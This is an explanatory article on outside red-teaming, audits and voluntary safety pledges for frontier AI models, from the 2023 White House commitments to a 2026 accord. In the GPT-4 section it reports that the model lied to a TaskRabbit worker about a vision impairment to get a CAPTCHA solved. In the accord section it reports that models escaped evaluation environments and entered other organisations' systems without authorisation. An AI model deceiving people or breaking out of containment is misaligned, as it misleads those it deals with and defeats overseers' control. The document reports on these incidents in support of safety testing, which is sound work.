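# External red-teaming and standardised safety testing of frontier AI models: who demanded it and how it works

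## What outside safety testing is and why it was demanded

External safety testing of an AI model is done by people who do not work for the company that built it. They try to establish what harm the model could do and how well the company has guarded against it. Since 2023, this testing has focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments, researchers and campaign groups have pressed the developers of these models to allow outside testing, and the developers have promised more than once to do so, beginning with commitments to the White House in 2023. Most of this testing is still voluntary.

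Two definitions of a frontier model are common. Several American laws define it as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead count a system as frontier while it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad range of tests. A model that passes the computing threshold stays above it permanently, but it stops being frontier under the second definition once it falls more than a year behind. A company that found a way to train a very capable model with much less computation might never reach the threshold. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use performance because risk follows more directly from what a model can do than from how much computation its training took. Counting operations has the advantage that a developer knows the number before any testing.

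### One release, five kinds of examination

Suppose a company called Tarn has finished training a model, Tarn 4, and wants to release it in two months. Tarn has a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such a document in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Under Tarn's framework, a model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon may not go on sale until its protections against that use have withstood deliberate attacks.

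The first numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Testers apply a benchmark in the same way to different models so that they can compare the results. Tarn's engineers give the model a few thousand exam questions, a script marks the answers, and by the evening they have a percentage to compare with the scores of last year's model and competitors' models. Tarn puts the percentage in a table in the system card, the report that companies often publish with a new model. A score like this rarely decides whether a company releases a model, but if the biology score has jumped, Tarn knows to examine that area more closely.

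A capability evaluation tests what Tarn 4 can do, whether or not it normally would. The testers want a version without its protections, because a refusal would not show what the model knows. Tarn's own staff do part of the work and an outside group of biologists does the rest. They concentrate on the steps where an amateur would get stuck, and describe their methods and findings in an evaluation report, which the system card may shorten to a paragraph. The results are used to decide whether Tarn 4 has crossed the line in the framework. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but not the ability to make a weapon.

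Suppose Tarn 4 could help someone make a weapon, which puts it over the framework's threshold. Tarn then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter that blocks certain answers. In a safeguard test, testers try to get the dangerous help from the model with all of these safeguards switched on. They report which attacks worked and how much effort each one took. Their findings can delay the release, because the framework requires Tarn to fix those weaknesses and test again.

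Most of what the testers did there was red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards, in order to find weaknesses. People also use red-teaming without a particular safeguard in mind. Tarn might give thirty outsiders, including a toxicologist, a fraud investigator and a native speaker of Amharic, loose instructions and a few weeks. They would send back the conversations that went wrong, each with a note on how serious it was. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people testing the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A list of questions drawn up beforehand would probably have missed this. Such findings mostly change small decisions, such as whether to add a filter or write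 a new automatic test, but a bad enough one can delay a launch.

The last activity is an audit, an outside check of whether a company did what a law, a standard or its own published framework requires. It mainly examines Tarn, and Tarn 4 only secondarily. The auditor reads test records and minutes, interviews staff and checks, for instance, whether the safeguard test took place before the release and on the version that Tarn then sold. The audit report goes to Tarn's board, perhaps to a regulator, and in a shortened form to the public. Because it may arrive months after the launch, it is more likely to change how Tarn handles its next model, or whether a hospital or an insurer will do business with Tarn, than to stop Tarn 4. Tarn could also pass an audit by complying fully with a framework that requires too little.

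People in the field often use these terms more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes benchmarking, red-teaming and audits as "evaluations", while Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the umbrella term and reserve "audit" for a rigorous check with deep access to non-public information. This inconsistency can make companies' promises unclear. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies have agreed to hire an "external auditor" to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing models, checking compliance, or both.

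### The trouble with self-assessment

Tarn knows more about Tarn 4 than anyone else, but it also earns nothing from the model until release, chooses which tests to run, and decides which results to publish. Testing can go wrong under these conditions even if everyone at Tarn is honest. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also note that members of close-knit groups learn to keep their doubts to themselves. Outside readers of the system card usually cannot tell under what conditions a test ran, or whether the company softened or omitted a bad result.

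The developer generally also decides whether outside evaluation happens at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) collects the wording of three safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible", which leaves each company to judge what is appropriate or feasible.

Advocates of outside testing rely heavily on examples from other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators had let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work, and the American drug trade, where approval before sale became mandatory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also acknowledge that outside reviewers can fail, as Enron's outside auditors did. An outsider who depends on the company for income can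 have much the same conflict of interest as an insider.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety, citing commercial incentives, the blindness that comes with familiarity, and gaps in coverage. The gaps in coverage are a poor argument for outside testing. The paper's evidence for them includes a report that attackers planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. No test before release could have revealed those attacks, whether the developer or an outsider ran it, so they are a reason to continue testing after release, whoever does it. Incentives and familiarity are better arguments for having someone else check the developer's work, but they don't justify dismissing it.

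There are also things that only the developer's staff can do well. They know how the model was made and where earlier versions misbehaved, and they can test it during training. For GPT-4, OpenAI built automatic tests that it could run on one intermediate version after another, faster than any outside contract would allow. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) want outsiders to have much deeper access than they usually get, but even they warn that remote evaluation exposes a model to theft and tampering. Ahmad and colleagues mention cases where intellectual property or legal constraints make external red-teaming impractical.

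The security objection has weakened somewhat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports wide academic agreement that secure facilities and procedures can allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, although practice lags well behind what is technically possible. The other advantages of insiders are real and will probably remain. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's statements about its own systems lack credibility despite its good access, while credible outsiders often have too little access. Much of the argument about external testing since 2023 has been about how to combine credibility with good access.

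### Someone else looks, or everyone sits the same test

Calls for "independent, standardised testing" combine two demands. Testing is external when someone other than the developer does it, and standardised when every model faces the same test under the same conditions. Tarn's engineers did standardised testing that was not external when they ran a public benchmark on their own model. The toxicologist with three weeks and loose instructions did external testing that was not standardised, so nobody could compare the toxicologist's notes with another expert's findings on a rival's model.

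Outside testing and standardised testing address different worries. An outside tester helps people judge whether to believe the company. A common test helps them judge whether Tarn 4 is more dangerous than its competitors, or whether a regulator is holding all developers to the same standard. A developer can game either one without the other. It can train on material close to the questions if it runs a standard test on itself, or look for the evaluator whose methods suit it if it hires outsiders without any standard.

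External testing has far outpaced standardisation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that outside evaluators typically worked under confidential, ad hoc contracts.

Part of the reason is that good standard tests are hard to write. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of real use, and that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment. Developers may also game a test if they know its contents. Red-teaming is also valuable partly because it has no script. Penetration testers, the hackers whom companies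 pay to attack their own systems, follow up whatever weakness they find, and Brundage and colleagues want AI testers to do the same rather than work through a checklist.

Still, red-teaming can supply material for standardised tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns the findings of human red-teamers into automated evaluations that it can repeat on later models. If other developers adopted these evaluations and ran them the same way, every developer's models could be tested for a problem that one outsider found.

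### From war games to GPT-4

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red standing for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending teams of mock attackers against classified computer systems, and in June 1997 it played the red team in a large Defense Department exercise with simulated cyberattacks. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have narrowed the practice. Red-teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, ideally before anyone had committed to it, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a model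 they have already built.

OpenAI had used outside red-teamers since the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, but its work on GPT-4 was on another scale. According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting in August 2022, the month in which the model finished training, and engaged more than 50 experts in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They worked with early versions that had few safeguards and with later ones whose safeguards were still in development. Those who looked at weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking suppliers' catalogues, and got it to find purchasable alternatives to a given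 compound. (The compound was a leukaemia drug, but the same procedure could have started from something dangerous.)

OpenAI also gave the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

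ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. This result was provisional because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgement would need experiments with both fine-tuning and the final version, but it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without those experiments. Although outsiders had tested the model, OpenAI still made nearly all the choices that make self-assessment a problem. It picked the testers (mostly people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, as it admitted), decided which versions they saw and wrote the published account.

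### Main steps, 2023 to December 2026

- **March 2023:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card.
- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **August 2023:** Hackers at the DEF CON conference hold what was then the largest public red-teaming of AI models.
- **September 2023:** Eight more companies join the White House commitments, as reported in ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* (2023).
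- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order that includes a definition of AI red-teaming.
- **November 2023:** Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- **May 2024:** The second summit meets in Seoul.
- **February 2025:** The third summit meets in Paris; Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
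- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **March 2026:** The nonprofit METR carries out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic.
- **July and August 2026:** METR and Redwood Research investigate an incident from inside OpenAI.
- **By September 2026:** Illinois has enacted SB 315, with an annual outside audit from 2028.
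- **Mid-September 2026:** Anthropic announces that the consulting firm Accenture will supply embedded evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and leaders of six companies sign a voluntary accord, the subject of WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
- **31 December 2026:** The deadline that the six companies have accepted for hiring an external auditor.

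## Company pledges, from the White House in 2023 to the accord of 2026

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on subjects from cybersecurity to watermarks for AI-generated images. The first, set out with the others in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commits the companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security.

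Each company pledged to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for major releases of new models, drawing on independent experts. The companies promised to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; what a model can do with access to tools or physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. OpenAI's outside testers had already tested GPT-4 for much of this, so for OpenAI at least, the pledge largely described existing practice. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of red-teaming.

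The document doesn't specify how many outsiders a company must bring in, how long they get, or what the company must do if they find something alarming. A company could hire one consultant for a week and make a weak case that it had drawn on independent experts.

The pledge covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. This exempted every model already on sale. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the pledge applies to practically every frontier model since. If it means the date of each release, a company need not test a new model that is only the second most powerful in the world, even if that model could help someone make a weapon.

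Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them could expect to outdo GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed them to very little. The White House therefore needed a different threshold for them. It chose each company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

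The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not say whose regulations, so it is unclear whether a European or a state law would release them. The White House called the pledges a first step towards binding obligations. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The companies' voluntary commitments stayed in place.

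At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were the American company xAI and six from other countries: Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), Zhipu.ai (China), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). According to Wang and colleagues, the eight Seoul commitments aim to improve risk management, increase accountability and provide enough transparency to outsiders. Their core is the safety framework, which gives auditors a written standard to check a company against where the law supplies none, as was the case in most countries.

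### What sixteen companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford tested how well the sixteen White House signatories had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the document's wording, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording such as "protect children", which makes it hard to decide whether a company has done enough.

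The researchers counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 as evidence, and left out journalism, leaks and outside analysis. A score of 0 therefore means that they did not find enough public evidence, and a company could have kept a promise without disclosing it.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. These totals are somewhat inflated, because companies that made no images or audio received full marks for watermarking them. Cohere earned 13 points out of 30, including four under this rule.

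The companies scored 35% on red-teaming, which was below the average. The three indicators were internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of all the risks named in the pledge. To pass on external red-teaming, a company had to describe an organised exercise and what the outsiders did in it. A bug bounty, in which a company pays whoever reports a flaw, was not enough. Eight of the sixteen companies passed, but the evidence they passed on varied widely.

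| Result on external red-teaming | Companies | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Outside experts or groups tested the company's models |
| Pass | Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI | The company took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge |
| Fail | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Salesforce | The company mentioned outside testers but gave too little detail, or relied on a bug bounty |
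| Fail | Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir | No clear evidence that outsiders had red-teamed the company's models |

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September 2023. Their only evidence of keeping the promise is that they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at the DEF CON hackers' conference the month before. That is not evidence that outsiders tested later models, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024. IBM had hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite models but failed the assessment because it did not explain how the firm worked. Without the DEF CON event, only four companies would pass, though some of the other twelve probably did more outside testing than they described.

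Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered all the risks in the pledge. Google had not shown that it tested the effects of tool use, and Microsoft had not shown that it tested for self-replication. The study scored five companies (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) as having published results of adversarial testing. Google's technical report on Gemini described three types of external testing but did not give results for any of them.

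It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better. An earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* also could not show whether the pledge caused the progress companies reported. Six of the first seven signatories answered questions about what they had done, and their answers showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

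Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and suit the kind of company that signs. They also recommend that pledges require each company to report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what it has done and whether it would have done so anyway. They single out Anthropic for praise for keeping a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions.

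### The accord of September 2026

The 2026 pledge adopted little of this advice. Its main author was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to Semafor and Politico reporting summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text.

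President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six executives: Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Despite its name, the accord applies to current frontier models. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed the earlier White House and Seoul commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign either.

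Each signatory undertakes to set up four layers of "controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It watches areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not break into technical systems.
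2. **An internal checking team.** Staff with the necessary authority make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

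Suppose Tarn's first layer includes an alarm that should sound whenever Tarn 4 tries to leave its test environment. Tarn's checking team sets it off every week to see whether anyone responds. The outside auditor reviews the records of these drills, perhaps repeats one, and finds that nobody answered the alarm on two weekends in October. The board committee reads this and asks management what it has done about weekends.

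Recent disclosures by three of the signatories explain the interest in such alarms. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their test environments.

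The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The last commitment is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

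The order of these dates is odd. An auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards that the company's controls must meet, and the board committee may review compliance before the auditor has examined anything. There is also no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The accord also neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a way of testing, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard explains, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. A different auditor could therefore examine each of the six companies against that company's internal standards, and the auditors' conclusions would be hard to compare.

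The four layers also don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings, or even the auditor's name, though the signatories say the layers will give customers and the public confidence. The public would have to take the company's word that the audit went well, which is much the same problem that outside auditing is supposed to solve.

AI Central's blog opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* is harsher. It argues that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the companies had spent September publicly asking for stricter rules than the ones they signed. On this view, the valuable part of the accord is a line about perhaps turning its measures into law later. The signatories would then have written rules they already comply with, while smaller competitors would have to pay for everything from scratch.

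The worry about costs is reasonable, since a small developer would find a permanent audit harder to afford than Google would. But the accord does not bind companies that did not sign, and Congress could write a law with lighter duties for small firms. The claim that every signatory already had all four layers is more doubtful. Having an outside group test a model for dangerous knowledge is different from letting an outsider assess all of a company's controls. If the companies already had both, the December deadlines for forming a team and hiring an auditor would have required almost nothing of them.

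### From attacking models to checking controls

Both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord bring in outsiders, but for different work.

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do | Help red-team new models | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| What calls for it | Each major public release within scope | No specific event; the controls run during training and deployment |
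| Risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological; cyber; tool use; self-replication; societal | Cyber, biological and chemical; models entering systems in unintended ways |
| Who receives the results | The public, in a report on each significant new model | An independent committee of the board |
| How long it lasts | Until regulation covers substantially the same issues | No end date; the signatories may support turning it into law |

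In the terms of the Tarn example, companies promised something close to a safeguard test and a capability evaluation in 2023, and something close to an audit in 2026. The change has an advantage, because a company could satisfy the 2023 wording by testing a model shortly before release, yet several of the 2026 incidents happened during companies' own evaluations. Monitoring throughout training might catch such behaviour, and an outsider who checks the monitoring can comment on every model the company is developing, including those it never releases.

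The disadvantage is that an auditor can find that every control works even if nobody outside the company has tried to break the model. A working alarm can still miss a kind of attack that its designers did not think of, which is what red-teamers look for. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows a company to hire red-teamers for the third layer. The White House statement of 3 December mentions only an auditor and does not settle the matter. The first contracts will show how the companies interpreted the phrase.

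The list of risks is also shorter. It no longer names radiological weapons, self-replication or bias, although the words "areas like" allow for risks it doesn't name. Bias is probably the most significant omission, because alarms and access controls do little to reveal it. To find it, people have to test the model on different groups and languages, as the 2023 signatories promised to do.

The accord's most serious omission, compared with the 2023 pledges, is a promise to publish reports. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories, however imperfectly, because many had published some of the reports they promised. Anyone who tried to score the accord's signatories the same way might find only a press release saying that a company had hired an auditor.

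The government's role has changed too. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts the accord's "self-policing" with the executive order of June 2026, which established government scrutiny of models before release. That scrutiny is also voluntary, so the two differ mainly in who examines the models. Prairie Public reports in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) that the order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence. A company could take part in both or, like Microsoft and Amazon, let the government test its models without joining the accord.

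### What can hold a company to its word

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, so a company that ignores it could face only damage to its reputation, pressure from its peers or penalties under existing laws.

Reputation can enforce a pledge only if people can see that a company has broken it. A missing report on a new model is easy to notice, and campaigners have complained publicly about such breaches. A late or superficial audit is much harder to detect if only the company's board reads the auditor's report. Even with the more open pledge of 2023, Wang and colleagues had to go through hundreds of documents, and they often could not tell a company that had done nothing from one that had not disclosed what it did. The December deadlines help a little, because journalists can ask each of the six companies on 1 January who its auditor is.

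Peer pressure has a mixed record. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, had the six highest scores in the 2025 study, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. But they are also the largest or most safety-minded developers, so membership may have had little to do with their scores. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, did not show publicly that outsiders had red-teamed their models. In 2026 Huang's canvassing helped produce six signatures, but two of the biggest companies at the lunch could still decline. Rivals who meet regularly to compare safety practices may learn from each other and feel some embarrassment if they are behind, but they also share an interest in keeping the common standard affordable.

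The legal route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

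A voluntary promise can fall under this rule. In January 2014 the FTC announced settlements with twelve businesses, including three American football teams, that had claimed to be current participants in Safe Harbor, a scheme for protecting Europeans' personal data. Their certifications had lapsed. No law required them to join the scheme, but their public claims to belong to it had to be true.

The same reasoning would cover some parts of the accord better than others. If Tarn announced on 1 January that an independent auditor was checking its controls when no such auditor existed, that would be a false statement of fact. It would be much harder to build a case on a board committee that Tarn had only "aimed" to convene, or on controls that turned out less "robust" than it had suggested. To treat a broken promise as deception, the FTC would usually have to show that the company misrepresented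 its intentions when it made the promise, or went on claiming to keep it after it had stopped.

A company could also dispute materiality by arguing that people choose a chatbot for its price and abilities, and that hardly any have heard of the accord. The FTC could respond by citing the accord's statement that the four layers are meant to give customers confidence. The FTC's argument would be stronger for a hospital or bank that had asked about audits before signing a contract than for someone using a free app.

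If the FTC won a case over a first violation of Section 5, it could generally order the company to stop, but it could fine the company only if the company broke that order or had already received formal notice that the practice was illegal. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the courts. An order can still be demanding. When the FTC accused Google of breaking its privacy promises with the social network Buzz, Google agreed in 2011 to independent privacy audits every two years for twenty years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could make a voluntary audit compulsory, though only for that company and only after something had gone wrong.

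Customers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so a case depends on whether the agency wants to bring one. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines, and he attended the meeting on 3 December. He may therefore want the companies to keep to the accord, or he may prefer not to draw attention to its failure. AI Central reports that on 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC disclosed an investigation into what OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had disclosed about their agents and how they contained them. That investigation began weeks before the accord, so it does not show whether the FTC would enforce the new pledge.

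## Pressure from researchers and campaign groups

Researchers and campaign groups cannot fine an AI company or order it to let testers in. Since 2023 they have pushed for outside testing by staging a public attack on the companies' chatbots, seeking legal protection for people who test models uninvited, grading the companies against one another, and complaining publicly when a company seemed to have broken a promise.

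### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2023 the groups AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence invited visitors to the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas to attack language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the platform. According to the organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part. The White House backed the event. Writing for its science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) described the event as the first public assessment of its kind.

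*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks, and that the winners received an expensive graphics card. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, show that one task was to make a model claim to hold a qualification, such as a therapist's licence, when the claim could do harm. Other tasks covered political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches and claims of sentience, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, so the attackers were not all security professionals.

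The organisers published their findings in 2024. Contestants found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules, but easy to get false statements out of them, including wrong arithmetic. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, said the event had shown wide gaps in the safety systems of models already on the market.

The format limited what anyone could find. Participants sent and received an average of about 74 messages each, and a contestant who tried every task in one session had less than two and a half minutes per task. That was enough time to try quick tricks, but not to test whether a model would help someone through weeks of work on a weapon. The event also came too late to affect any model's release, and the companies had no obligation to fix what contestants found. Its main achievement was getting eight developers to let members of the public attack their models in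 front of the press.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) described the 2024 contest as "less flashy and more procedural". Participants worked on a single model and practised reporting its flaws, using Inspect, an open-source testing tool from UK AISI. This was closer to the everyday problem of outside researchers, who may find a flaw and then struggle to get a company to accept the report.

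### Permission to test uninvited

Participants at DEF CON had the companies' permission to attack their chatbots, but independent researchers usually do not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that their terms of service prohibited much of the work outsiders do to find flaws, including jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account or sue them for doing this.

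Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had investigated what Southen and Gary Marcus called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

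It is harder to say how much research such rules have prevented. Much of the evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors acknowledge that these left out anyone the rules had deterred altogether. Their examples of legal threats come mostly from older fields such as computer security, though they also cite OpenAI's argument, in a copyright case, that The New York Times had hacked ChatGPT.

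They asked companies for two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company will not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. These usually require researchers to report a flaw promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (often 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. The company also should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.
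- **A technical safe harbour.** The company will try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and will reinstate any that it suspends by mistake. It could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers and answer for any misuse, or it could set up an open appeals process.

One worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so someone who used a flaw to commit fraud would not be covered. This reply works less well for the promise not to block researchers' accounts, because a company that sees a stream of questions about nerve agents has to decide whether to block the user before it can know how they will behave. Vetting researchers in advance would help, although a company could still choose only friendly universities to do the vetting. Neither promise would protect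 anyone from criminal law, which matters most for image generators, since even a tester may commit a crime by producing certain images.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI had already changed its rules, the clearest case of a company doing so because of the campaign. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour from ordinary security work to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear.

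Progress elsewhere has been slower. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. It concluded that independent research on breaching safeguards would still violate those terms, and proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum. The comparison covered terms and usage policies, but companies often put a safe harbour in a separate disclosure policy. OpenAI's disclosure policy may therefore permit research that its terms forbid, and researchers have to work out which document prevails.

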